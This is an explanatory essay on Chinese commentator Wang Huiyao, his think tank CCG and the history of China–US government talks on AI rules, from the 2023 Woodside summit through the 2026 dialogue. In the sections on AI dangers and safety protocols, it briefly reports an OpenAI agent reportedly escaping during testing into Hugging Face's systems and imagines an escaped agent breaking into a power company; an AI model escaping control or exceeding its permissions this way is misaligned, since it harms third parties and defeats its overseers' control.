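# Wang Huiyao's commentary on China–US talks about artificial intelligence

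## Wang Huiyao, his think tank and the Woodside summit

Wang Huiyao, who signs his English-language columns Henry Huiyao Wang, is a Chinese policy commentator and the founder of the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing. Most of his work concerns trade, migration and China's relations with the West, but he also wants the Chinese and US governments to discuss artificial intelligence and set rules for it together. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their delegations held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

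Wang writes largely for foreign readers and argues for a policy that his government also favors. How far readers can rely on his columns therefore depends partly on who he is and how freely he writes.

### From the commerce ministry to CCG

Wang was born in Hangzhou in 1958 and entered university in Guangdong in 1977, the year the universities reopened after the Cultural Revolution. He then worked at China's commerce ministry, according to *Competition is fine, but let’s do it Olympic-style*, an interview by the journalist John Vandaele that MO* Magazine published in September 2026. He later earned an MBA from the University of Windsor and a doctorate from the University of Western Ontario, both in Canada, served as the province of Québec's trade representative in Hong Kong and mainland China, and held senior posts at Canadian engineering companies.

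In 2008 he founded CCG with Mable Lu Miao, who still leads it with him. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang appointed him a counselor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Counselors advise the government and are distinct from state councilors, who are senior members of it. Wang also sits on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of eight small parties that the Chinese Communist Party permits. These parties accept Communist leadership and do not compete with it for power. He also writes opinion pieces for the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*.

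In *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks for the Berlin institute MERICS, Grünberg and Stec (2024) judge that CCG puts outreach ahead of research. This fits what CCG mostly does, which is hold meetings. Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. In official talks, delegations speak for their governments and can commit them. Track II dialogue brings together scholars, retired officials and other experts, who can't commit anyone but can try out ideas and report back. Track 1.5 includes both serving officials and experts. Wang has long promoted Track II and practices it himself. In April 2025 he took a group of Chinese scholars to the United States to meet academics and business leaders. The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed him in New York afterward, called it the first such trip by a Chinese think tank since President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs.

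### How independent CCG is

CCG calls itself non-governmental, and legally it is. It belongs to no ministry or university, and according to its website, its money comes from donations and grants from Chinese private companies and multinationals. According to The East is Read, a newsletter that CCG hosts, the UN's Economic and Social Council has granted CCG special consultative status as a non-governmental organization. Grünberg and Stec class CCG as a "civil" think tank, private and without official government affiliation. CCG is not among the 29 "national high-end think tanks" whose work can go up to the top leadership, all of which are official bodies, public universities or institutes attached to them.

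But under rules from 2017, a private think tank in China must still register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and answer to a sponsor, either a social science federation or a government unit. The sponsor reviews its political work, personnel, seminars and contacts with foreigners. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its registration. Closure is a real risk. The Unirule Institute of Economics, which five professors founded in 1993 to argue for market reform, had to shut in 2019. Grünberg and Stec conclude that room for truly independent think tanks in China "has become negligible."

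Critics of CCG also link it to the united front, a network of party and state agencies through which the Communist Party co-opts people outside its ranks. The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020) describes the targets as representatives of ethnic minorities, religious movements, business, science and politics, in China and overseas. The critics' case rests mainly on positions Wang has held. He was a vice chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association, a body for Chinese people who have studied abroad, which the party's United Front Work Department guides. By CCG's account, he stayed on the association's council until 2021. He has also been a director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, which answers to the same department.

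These posts became an issue in Washington in May 2018. The Wilson Center, a research institute, had invited Wang to a panel on Chinese influence operations, and Senator Marco Rubio wrote to ask it to disclose Wang's connection to the United Front Work Department. Wang did not confirm that he would attend and visited other American institutes instead. Two days after the panel, Jonas Parello-Plesner of the Hudson Institute published *Raising the Red Flag* (2018), subtitled "The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front." The affair did Wang little lasting harm in the United States. He visited the Wilson Center the following year and spoke at one of its online panels in 2020.

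CCG responded at length in March 2023. It said that Wang's role at the scholars' association was an advisory seat on a council, not a job, and denied that the association had founded, run or financed CCG. However, a 2015 CCG press release had named a committee of the association as one of CCG's initiators. CCG said that the release was wrong, and that its staff had thought it useful to claim a link with an organization more than a century old because private think tanks in China face strict legal requirements. When the MERICS study appeared in 2024, CCG said in another statement that it is neither a government nor a party body and exists to improve communication between China and the rest of the world.

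The explanation about the press release is believable, since an organization that needs a sponsor to exist has good reason to borrow a respectable name. But it also amounts to an admission that CCG once described its origins inaccurately because that was useful, and a reader may wonder whether CCG calls itself "independent" to foreigners for the same reason. CCG has other ties to the party-state besides the scholars' association. A profile by CCG says that it belongs to a think tank alliance that the finance ministry set up and is a research base for a Communist Party body that coordinates policy on skilled workers. The profile also names former ministers and vice ministers among CCG's senior figures. None of this proves that anyone in the party directs what Wang writes. Grünberg and Stec, who are critical of the arrangement, say that the links are "not a direct confirmation" and only make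 it likely that CCG is closer to the party-state than it admits.

There is also evidence from inside China that Wang is not a mere mouthpiece. In 2020, nationalists online called him a traitor after he and CCG backed a plan to make permanent residence easier for foreigners to obtain. The following year, CCG held an event at which scholars criticized the way China presents itself abroad, and posts about it began to disappear from Chinese social media. At a CCG seminar in October 2023, think tank researchers complained about needing approval to travel or meet foreigners, and about having to repeat official messages that persuade nobody. Hayward (2018), who interviewed Chinese think tank scholars, argues that Western observers focus on whether think tanks are independent and so miss a real contest in China over how far the country should open itself to the world. Wang favors opening.

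Grünberg and Stec put CCG among China's "unofficial diplomats," organizations that explain Beijing's positions to foreigners and test how foreigners react to an idea, without the government having to acknowledge it as its own. They quote a column Wang wrote for the *New York Times* in March 2022 as an example of a message that promotes China's role in the world. In it, he offered China as a neutral mediator between Russia and Ukraine. He made much the same offer in MO* Magazine four and a half years later.

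Wang's agreement with Beijing that China and the United States should talk about AI tells an outsider almost nothing about what Chinese experts think in private. He can freely object to American policy, but openly criticizing Chinese policy is risky, so the absence of such criticism from a column doesn't show that he has none. His columns are also not a reliable sign of what Beijing will do, because civil think tanks have the least direct influence on policy of any in China. Wang's years as a counselor gave him better access than most of their staff have, but advisers don't make the decisions. His case that joint rules on AI would make people safer can still be tested, because whether it is right does not depend on who sponsors CCG.

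### What Biden and Xi agreed on AI

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Relations were poor, and both governments had kept expectations low. The main results did not concern AI. China agreed to curb the trade in fentanyl ingredients, and the two militaries were to resume contacts that Beijing had suspended in August 2022.

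The presidents agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI, but did not say who would attend, how often the delegations would meet or what would be on the agenda. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), called this "a modest deliverable" and compared what each government published about it. According to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed that the talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. The Chinese statement was vaguer, listing AI with counter-narcotics and other matters on which the two countries should cooperate through existing or new channels.

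The American sentence by implication limits the talks to the dangers of the most capable systems. The Chinese wording makes AI a field for cooperation in general, which could include safety but also trade, research or access to technology. Chinese specialists soon began to interpret it. Li (2024), an analyst at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, described the outcome as a dialogue mechanism on a "common concern for all mankind." In a paper that the Washington institute CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, researchers at Tsinghua University saw some consensus on basic principles for military AI. They expected more from subjects some way from the White House's stated agenda, such as the social problems that AI causes and its use against crime and terrorism.

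Access to technology was the most contentious of these subjects because of export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Training the strongest AI models takes large numbers of these chips, so the controls affect what Chinese companies can build. Washington defended the controls as narrow national security measures. Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China back, and Xi pressed Biden at Woodside to lift controls on sensitive equipment. The economic results that Huang and colleagues list are largely symbolic and don't include relief from the controls. The two governments thus agreed to discuss the risks of AI while the United States was trying to keep the hardware essential to it from China. A Chinese delegation had little reason to treat chips as a separate matter, though an American one could.

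Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the Carnegie commentary, advised Washington to watch which Chinese agency attended the talks. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written the country's AI regulations and was the lead author of its Global AI Governance Initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit earlier that month, and the two agencies had different expertise and concerns. Sheehan also advised putting off formal, binding agreements. He argued that domestic regulation would do more than any treaty to determine how companies build AI systems, so the two governments should first learn how each other's rules work and share methods that had proved useful.

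### Wang on the summit

Chinese officials called the understandings reached at Woodside the "San Francisco vision." *To move China-US relations on track of healthy, stable, sustainable development* (2023), which the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily ran three days after the meeting, attributes the phrase to Xi. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who is easily confused with Wang Huiyao in English-language reports, briefed the press on the summit the same day, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the views in that briefing are the minister's.

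An English-language search found no columns by Wang Huiyao about the summit from November 2023 to January 2024, though he may have published some in Chinese. He discussed it in a *South China Morning Post* column of May 2024, *Stakes have never been higher for US-China cooperation to get into gear*. He writes there that the exchanges between Wang Yi and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, build on the San Francisco vision, Beijing's name for the summit's understandings, and on a telephone call between the two presidents in April 2024. The column's passage on AI starts with the Geneva meeting and does not mention that Biden and Xi had arranged at Woodside for such talks.

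Wang also asks for more than the two countries had arranged. He wants them to work together on international norms and standards for AI. According to Sheehan, the American statement after the summit promised talks and the Chinese one promised cooperation, but neither promised rules.

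## Wang's argument for joint rules on AI

AI takes up two of the seventeen paragraphs in Wang's *South China Morning Post* column of May 2024. Half the sentences in them report the Geneva meeting, including who led each delegation, and three make his case for rules on AI. Wang calls peace "the most pressing challenge facing humanity today" and gives the most space to Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. He opens with climate change and returns to it with concrete suggestions, such as joint funding for research on renewable energy. He also wants to reform the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, ease visa rules and encourage academic exchange.

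A search turned up one later piece in which he discusses such rules, though he may have written others. This is *From Strategic Rivalry to Strategic Stability*, a comment on Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, with one paragraph on AI out of fifteen. Neither piece is an essay on the subject, so a reader has to assemble Wang's argument from remarks in different parts of the 2024 column:

1. AI brings challenges that "demand cooperative governance."
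2. As superpowers, China and the United States share a moral responsibility to deal with such problems together.
3. Their recent diplomacy shows that they can cooperate.
4. They should therefore develop international norms and standards for AI, and make bilateral agreements on AI ethics and safety protocols.

### Why AI's dangers might need two governments

In 2024 Wang didn't say which dangers he meant, or why one government couldn't handle them alone. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), addresses both questions in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). Advanced AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier, and it could help small groups or even individuals misuse biology in ways that once required a state laboratory. In both cases, a system built by a company in one country can harm people in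 the other. Xiao also warns that if one government's AI system malfunctions in a crisis, the other may mistake the failure for an attack.

These are good reasons for some cooperation. If American companies stop their models from helping to design a pathogen but a Chinese company publishes a model that will help, the American safeguards do little good, and the same is true with the countries reversed. A hotline also needs both governments. But each country can deal with much of what people fear from AI under its own laws, whatever the other does. It can protect children from harmful chatbots, for example, or retrain workers who lose their jobs. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends these subjects anyway, because they are probably the least politically sensitive and would let the governments show goodwill. So the easiest subjects to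 discuss are among those where cooperation matters least, and Wang's phrase about "challenges" covers them all.

Xiao also cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent, a system that completes tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao takes this as evidence that international cooperation is important when AI fails unexpectedly. But anyone can download an open-source model, and the two governments had not held official talks on AI for two years, so the Chinese help did not depend on any agreement between them. If anything, the incident is an argument for publishing models openly.

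### Whether two powers should write rules for everyone

Wang says China and the United States have a special responsibility on climate change because they emit the most carbon. On AI, the only reason he gives is that they are superpowers, but he could have made a similar argument. Companies in the two countries build most of the strongest systems, so their governments have the most influence over how safe those systems are. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a sign that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. Wang also tied responsibility to resources in September 2026, when he told MO* Magazine that China was taking on more responsibility as it grew richer. He pointed out that it had become the UN's second-largest donor and had given the World Health Organization an additional $500 million while the United States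 had withdrawn.

The power to prevent harm may well create a duty to use it, but not a right to make rules for other people. In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, Wong (2025) objected to an account of AI centered on the United States and China. Chinese Premier Li Qiang raised a related worry in 2025. According to China Daily, he warned that without coordinated global governance, AI could become limited to a few countries and companies and leave the Global South behind. He wanted a framework of rules based on broad international consensus.

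Wang would probably agree with Li. In the paragraph after his passage on AI, he asks Beijing and Washington to make global institutions more inclusive and give developing countries more power in them. But he is writing about the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in general, and he doesn't connect the point to AI. He also doesn't say whether the two governments would write the norms first and then take them to the UN, or negotiate there as two members among many. If they wrote the norms first, other countries would find it hard to change a text that the two strongest AI powers had already agreed on.

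Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, addresses the objection in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun denies wanting a "G2," in which the two countries would run the world's affairs, but argues that no global framework can work without both. Sun would put their joint projects on the UN's agenda. This is a good argument for including both countries, though it doesn't entitle them to go first.

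The objection is weak against the bilateral part of Wang's proposal. If two governments promise to warn each other of accidents, they bind only themselves, and other countries may be safer as a result. The objection is stronger against a common test for AI models, because a company in Brazil or India might have to pass the test to sell its product abroad, even though its own government had no say in it.

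Moral responsibility is also a weak basis for predicting what governments will do. Xiao appeals to self-interest, arguing that neither country would gain if small groups had such dangerous capabilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported his view that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead.

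### The Iran example

To show that China and the United States can work together, Wang mentions a visit to Washington by China's climate envoy and a conference at Harvard. His main example is their cooperation during a crisis in the Middle East. He writes, without giving dates, that after Israel attacked an Iranian consulate building in Damascus, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called Foreign Minister Wang Yi to ask for China's help, and Wang Yi urged his Iranian counterpart to show restraint. Wang Huiyao says this "no doubt helped temper Iran's retaliation against Israel."

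The dates don't support Wang Huiyao's claim. Israel struck the building on 1 April 2024, and Blinken and Wang Yi spoke on 11 April. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April. China's foreign ministry made public a call between Wang Yi and the Iranian foreign minister, but that call took place on 15 April, after the attack was over, so it cannot have tempered it.

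Chinese diplomats may have sent Tehran a private message before the attack, but Wang offers no evidence of one. Blinken had also sought help from Turkey, Saudi Arabia and others, so it is hard to tell whose appeal, if any, influenced Iran. The call of 15 April, after the attack, may have helped restrain Iran, which did not retaliate when Israel struck near the Iranian city of Isfahan on 19 April. That would be a smaller achievement than the one Wang describes, and "no doubt" is too strong even for that.

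Even a sounder example would differ from the case of AI. Blinken asked China to talk to a third country when both powers wanted calm, whereas rules on AI would require each government to restrain its own companies for years in an industry where it is trying to beat the other. The two countries had a poor record of talks on AI when they prepared to try again in May 2026. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) judged that previous dialogues had "ended in failure," but thought that this time could be different.

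Wang has promoted Track II meetings for years, and they would have given him better evidence. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019 between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology. Experts can evidently keep working together while their governments quarrel, but Xiao thinks the main obstacles to progress in the official talks are political.

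### Dialogue, norms, standards and agreements

Governments can cooperate on AI through dialogues, norms, technical standards and binding agreements, which limit their freedom to very different degrees. In a dialogue, officials explain their policies and need not promise anything. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that need not be legally binding, such as the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test that someone can check a system against. For example, "Developers should keep their models from helping terrorists" is a norm, while a set of 500 questions about making pathogens, with a limit on how many a model may answer, would be a technical standard. A binding agreement creates legal obligations and usually sets out the consequences of breaking them and how a party can leave.

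In 2024 Wang takes dialogue for granted because the Geneva meeting had just happened. He clearly asks for norms. By "standards" he may mean technical standards, or only standards of behavior, which would add little to the norms. He never asks for anything legally binding, so his "bilateral agreements" could be treaties or joint statements of just a few lines.

After the Beijing summit in 2026, Wang asked only for dialogue on AI, which was less than he had sought two years earlier. He wrote that if the two countries "can continue discussing guardrails," the strategic stability that Trump and Xi had embraced would acquire "real institutional meaning rather than remaining a diplomatic slogan." The word "continue" overstated recent contact, since there had been no official round of talks for two years. In 2024 Wang wanted agreements on AI to reduce risks from the technology, but in 2026 he valued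 the talks at least partly as proof that the wider relationship had improved.

Wang became more specific about the dangers, naming the misuse of AI (including by non-state actors), autonomous weapons and crisis escalation. His list resembles the agenda that US media reported for the summit, which covered autonomous weapons, the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors and unexpected behavior by AI systems, according to The Wire China. Wang does not mention unexpected behavior, so his list mainly covers what people might do with AI rather than systems that go wrong without anyone intending harm.

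The Chinese government has since used wording close to Wang Huiyao's from 2024. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Nothing suggests that the minister took the idea from Wang Huiyao, but the similarity confirms that the two men want much the same thing on this subject. Like Wang Huiyao, the minister spoke of discussing rules without saying what they should contain.

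### What a safety protocol could contain

Wang doesn't explain what he means by "safety protocols." At the time of the 2026 summit, Bessent used the word "protocol" for a set of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that he ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. An engineer might take the term to mean a procedure for testing a system or shutting it down.

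Notice of serious incidents, for example, would require fairly little of either side. Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent that escapes and starts to interfere with a power company's computers in the other. Under a simple protocol, the developer would alert its own government, and a designated office there would call its counterpart within a few hours. The caller would explain that the intrusion was an accident, identify the computers the agent had reached, and say whether the developer had stopped it. A report on the cause would follow some weeks later. The governments would have to agree in advance on which incidents were serious enough to report.

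Even in the first call, the caller admits that a company in its country lost control of an agent able to break into a power company. To help stop the agent, the other government may have to reveal which of its defenses failed. The later report is more sensitive, because it could describe a weakness that other systems share and that the recipient's intelligence services could exploit before anyone repaired it. Neither side would need to hand over training data, source code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

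Former US officials have presented this kind of disclosure as a reason for Washington to take part. They think safety talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The prospect of revealing these things would give Chinese officials an equally good reason to say as little as possible.

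The two countries already publicly accuse each other of security flaws, which is an argument for a private channel. Xiao recalls that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. But a channel between governments is useless if companies don't tell them about problems. Companies, universities and specialists have much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". A country that wants to warn others about accidents must first make sure that it hears about them itself. This supports Matt Sheehan's advice after Woodside to put domestic regulation ahead of treaties.

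More ambitious protocols would reveal more information. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, suggests that researchers compare data on how models fail and which tools best evaluate them, and then hold joint red-team exercises, in which they probe advanced models for ways to misuse them. Castro thinks none of this requires trust, which is plausible for comparing evaluation tools but hard to believe of joint red-teaming. Researchers who discover how to make a model carry out a cyberattack have learned something both militaries would like to know, and the intellectual property protections Castro recommends would not keep it from them.

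### Compliance, chips and the Tsinghua proposals

Wang doesn't say how either side would check that the other was keeping its commitments. A government would discover some failures to report incidents by itself, because it can see an accident that reaches its own networks, but it would miss one that stays inside a foreign laboratory. To verify a promise about how companies train or test their models, inspectors would need access to the companies.

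Wang's 2026 interview with MO* Magazine is headlined "Competition is fine, but let's do it Olympic-style". The magazine introduces it as an interview about China's economy, trade and the war in Ukraine, so the headline is not good evidence of his views on AI. Applied to AI, the analogy would be demanding, because Olympic athletes compete under common rules and testers can arrive unannounced to take a sample. Wang doesn't propose anything similar for AI companies in either of his columns.

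He also avoids the question of export controls. His 2024 passage on AI doesn't mention them, and in 2026 he brings up Trump's changing position on selling Nvidia's chips to China only to illustrate how competitive the field has become. Keeping the subjects apart has some merit, since a plan for accident warnings that had to wait for a deal on chips might wait a long time. But Beijing may not want to keep them apart. Ahead of talks expected in September 2026, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times that the likeliest result was "a handful of toothless risk management clauses." Chen thought China's real concerns were access to technology and relief from export controls, and expected no American compromise on either. If that is right, Chinese negotiators have an incentive to hold back on safety until they get something in return.

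Xiao proposes a smaller concession, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington could agree to that without lifting any existing controls. Xiao criticizes Washington for seeking to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks. Wang's two columns don't criticize Chinese AI policy. Xiao's criticism of Beijing is mild, but it shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can publish some.

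The rest of Xiao's program is also much more detailed than Wang's. To counter misuse by criminals and terrorists, Xiao suggests that the two governments list kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also make their methods for marking AI-generated content compatible. To address malfunctions, Xiao wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly and compare methods of evaluation, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Xiao keeps the social subjects favored in the earlier Tsinghua paper, which CSIS translated, but treats failures of the most advanced systems as a separate subject.

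Sun is cautious about military AI because verification is difficult and trust is scarce, and advises the Chinese and US governments to build on principles they already share before attempting technical cooperation. Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule of human control over nuclear weapons, and would extend the rule to other strategic systems, which Track II talks would identify. For civilian AI, Sun proposes that China and the United States develop a system of risk tiers that many other countries could accept.

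Xiao proposes a smaller first step than anything in Wang's column or Sun's article. Each government would name emergency contact points at the relevant agencies, which the two sides could do before agreeing on any norms. These contact points could grow into a proper crisis channel as the dialogue matured.

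## What the official talks have produced

Wang Huiyao expects China–US talks to produce norms and standards for AI. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and the clearest result since then has been one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the US National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation at the first round of talks in Geneva. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement.

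Each government published its own account of the discussion. Both called it constructive, but the White House added that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

Singer blames the poor result on a mismatch. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, whereas the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Chhabra and Center were national security officials, and the Chinese delegation included people from the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the two agencies Matt Sheehan had told Washington to look out for. But a diplomat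 led the Chinese delegation, and China's own account of the meeting fits Singer's description of what the Chinese wanted.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting had no significant results. He thinks it was still an important step, because it was the first such meeting and the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Sun goes further and says that the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. That is hard to accept, since more than two years passed before the next round.

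Wang's column from the same month gives a more favorable impression of the meeting. He moves straight from it to his call for common rules, as if the meeting had helped make them possible. He does not mention that the Chinese delegation had complained about American restrictions, or explain why a second round might be difficult to arrange.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan calls this their first substantive joint statement on the risks of AI to national security. It is a norm rather than a treaty, and it includes no definitions or means of verifying compliance. A news search found no comment on it by Wang Huiyao, though he may have made one.

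The Geneva talks may have helped produce the statement, but they can't have been its origin. According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the two governments must have started work on it at least six months before their delegations met in Geneva. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* nevertheless credits the talks with the statement. If it had come out of them, it would be good evidence for Wang's view.

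Another possible source is the Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, described it at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He said the experts had agreed, among other points, on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and he was proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Chris Meserole, a former Brookings expert who helped start the dialogue, said that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had first emerged between two rivals and then reached other countries, and that the organizers hoped norms for AI would do the same.

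The experts published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024 because they lacked shared definitions. The Lima statement followed three months later. Kahl did not claim that the presidents took the principle from the experts, and the organizers of a dialogue have an obvious interest in seeing its influence in later events. The principle was already American policy. Still, the experts had spent five years establishing what each side could accept, which may well have helped the diplomats.

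### China's refusal in Seoul

Two months before Lima, China declined to sign a similar text at a summit on military AI in Seoul, where 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a nonbinding "blueprint for action." GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the blueprint's pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signaled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly.

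The Seoul pledge was broader than the Lima statement. It covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government that wants to use AI to detect incoming missiles could accept the Lima statement more easily. That may be why China agreed in Lima, though it may also have preferred to settle the matter with Washington directly.

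### What "human control" rules out

The difference matters when one applies the Lima statement to particular uses of AI. Suppose first that an AI system analyzes data from satellites and radar and warns of an attack. The statement does not rule this out, because the system only reports and a person still decides. But the person's decision may depend entirely on the report. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system might raise fewer false alarms, but it might also be right so often that nobody in Petrov's position would think to doubt it.

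In the second case, an AI system recommends a nuclear strike to a commander, who has a few minutes to approve or reject it. Whether the commander is really in control depends on how much time there is, whether the commander can examine the evidence, and whether the system offers any alternative. The presidents' statement does not address any of these conditions, so it leaves this case open as well. A government could require only a signature and still maintain that a human had made the decision.

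The third case is automatic retaliation, in which a system detects nuclear explosions on its own country's territory and launches missiles without human approval. The statement excludes this, but a leader might switch the system on during a crisis and later argue that doing so was the human decision. That argument is strained, because the leader would have decided only that missiles should launch under certain conditions, and the machine would determine whether those conditions had been met. But with no agreed definition of "control" or "decision," the other side could appeal only to the ordinary meaning of the words.

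So the statement prohibits the most frightening use of AI but permits the uses that armed forces are more likely to want. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and that the two governments should also consider AI's benefits there. That seems reasonable, since better analysis of sensor data could expose a false alarm or give a president a few more minutes to think.

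Sun therefore proposes that the two sides break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step and agree on red lines. They might agree, for example, that no warning from an AI system should reach a president until a separate sensor has confirmed it. Such an agreement would cover some of what the Lima statement leaves open, but it would be difficult to verify. Sullivan points out that inspectors can't count algorithms as they count missiles and warheads, let alone work out everything an algorithm can do.

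### Was the promise too easy?

Hardly anyone seems to want AI to control nuclear weapons, so the two presidents may have promised only what they would have done anyway. This is clearly true of the United States, since Chhabra had described human control as a long-standing American policy before the Seoul summit.

Sullivan answers that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit." He writes that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would visibly set China apart from Russia. China's refusal in Seoul supports him. Something changed between September and November, even if part of the change was in the wording.

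However, Sullivan mainly shows that the statement was hard to obtain, not that it made anyone safer. He also served in the government that obtained it. There is no public evidence that either country has changed its nuclear forces or plans as a result. The benefit is probably more modest. An official in either country who proposes automatic retaliation now has to explain away the president's public statement, and other governments can quote it if they suspect a breach. Norms often work this way, and even a small restraint is worth having when the risk is nuclear war.

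Wang can fairly cite the statement as a case in which talks led to a norm, but it is a less encouraging precedent for the AI testing standards he wants next. The two governments needed more than a year to agree on a principle that required no concession from the United States. Testing standards would require companies in both countries to spend time and money, and the models would change while the diplomats negotiated.

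### The gap and the new dialogue

After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, during the two-year gap in formal talks, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Sun. But that autumn China also announced new export controls on rare earths, which are critical to making microchips. Sullivan saw the controls as a sign of how sharp the competition had become.

Four days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not say what the talks would cover. Bessent, who wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries "check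 brakes before setting off," which could apply to many dangers besides non-state actors obtaining those models.

Bessent's timetable was too optimistic. On 24 July the Chinese foreign ministry was still saying only that it was willing to carry out the leaders' agreement on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The first exchange came on 20 September, eighteen weeks after the summit, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The round's other business included tariff cuts and plans for councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

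Bessent and He are senior enough to make agreements, unlike the officials who met in Geneva. But they are responsible for the economy, and when the same people discuss AI safety and tariffs in the same round, either side can easily demand a concession on one in return for progress on the other.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the most definite agreement so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The two sides established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. After Woodside, the Americans had written about risks and the Chinese about cooperation in general. This time the texts were almost identical, except that Trump preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House promised the next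 exchange "by" November while the Chinese government promised it "in" November. The mention of benefits gave Beijing something closer to the broad agenda it had wanted in 2023.

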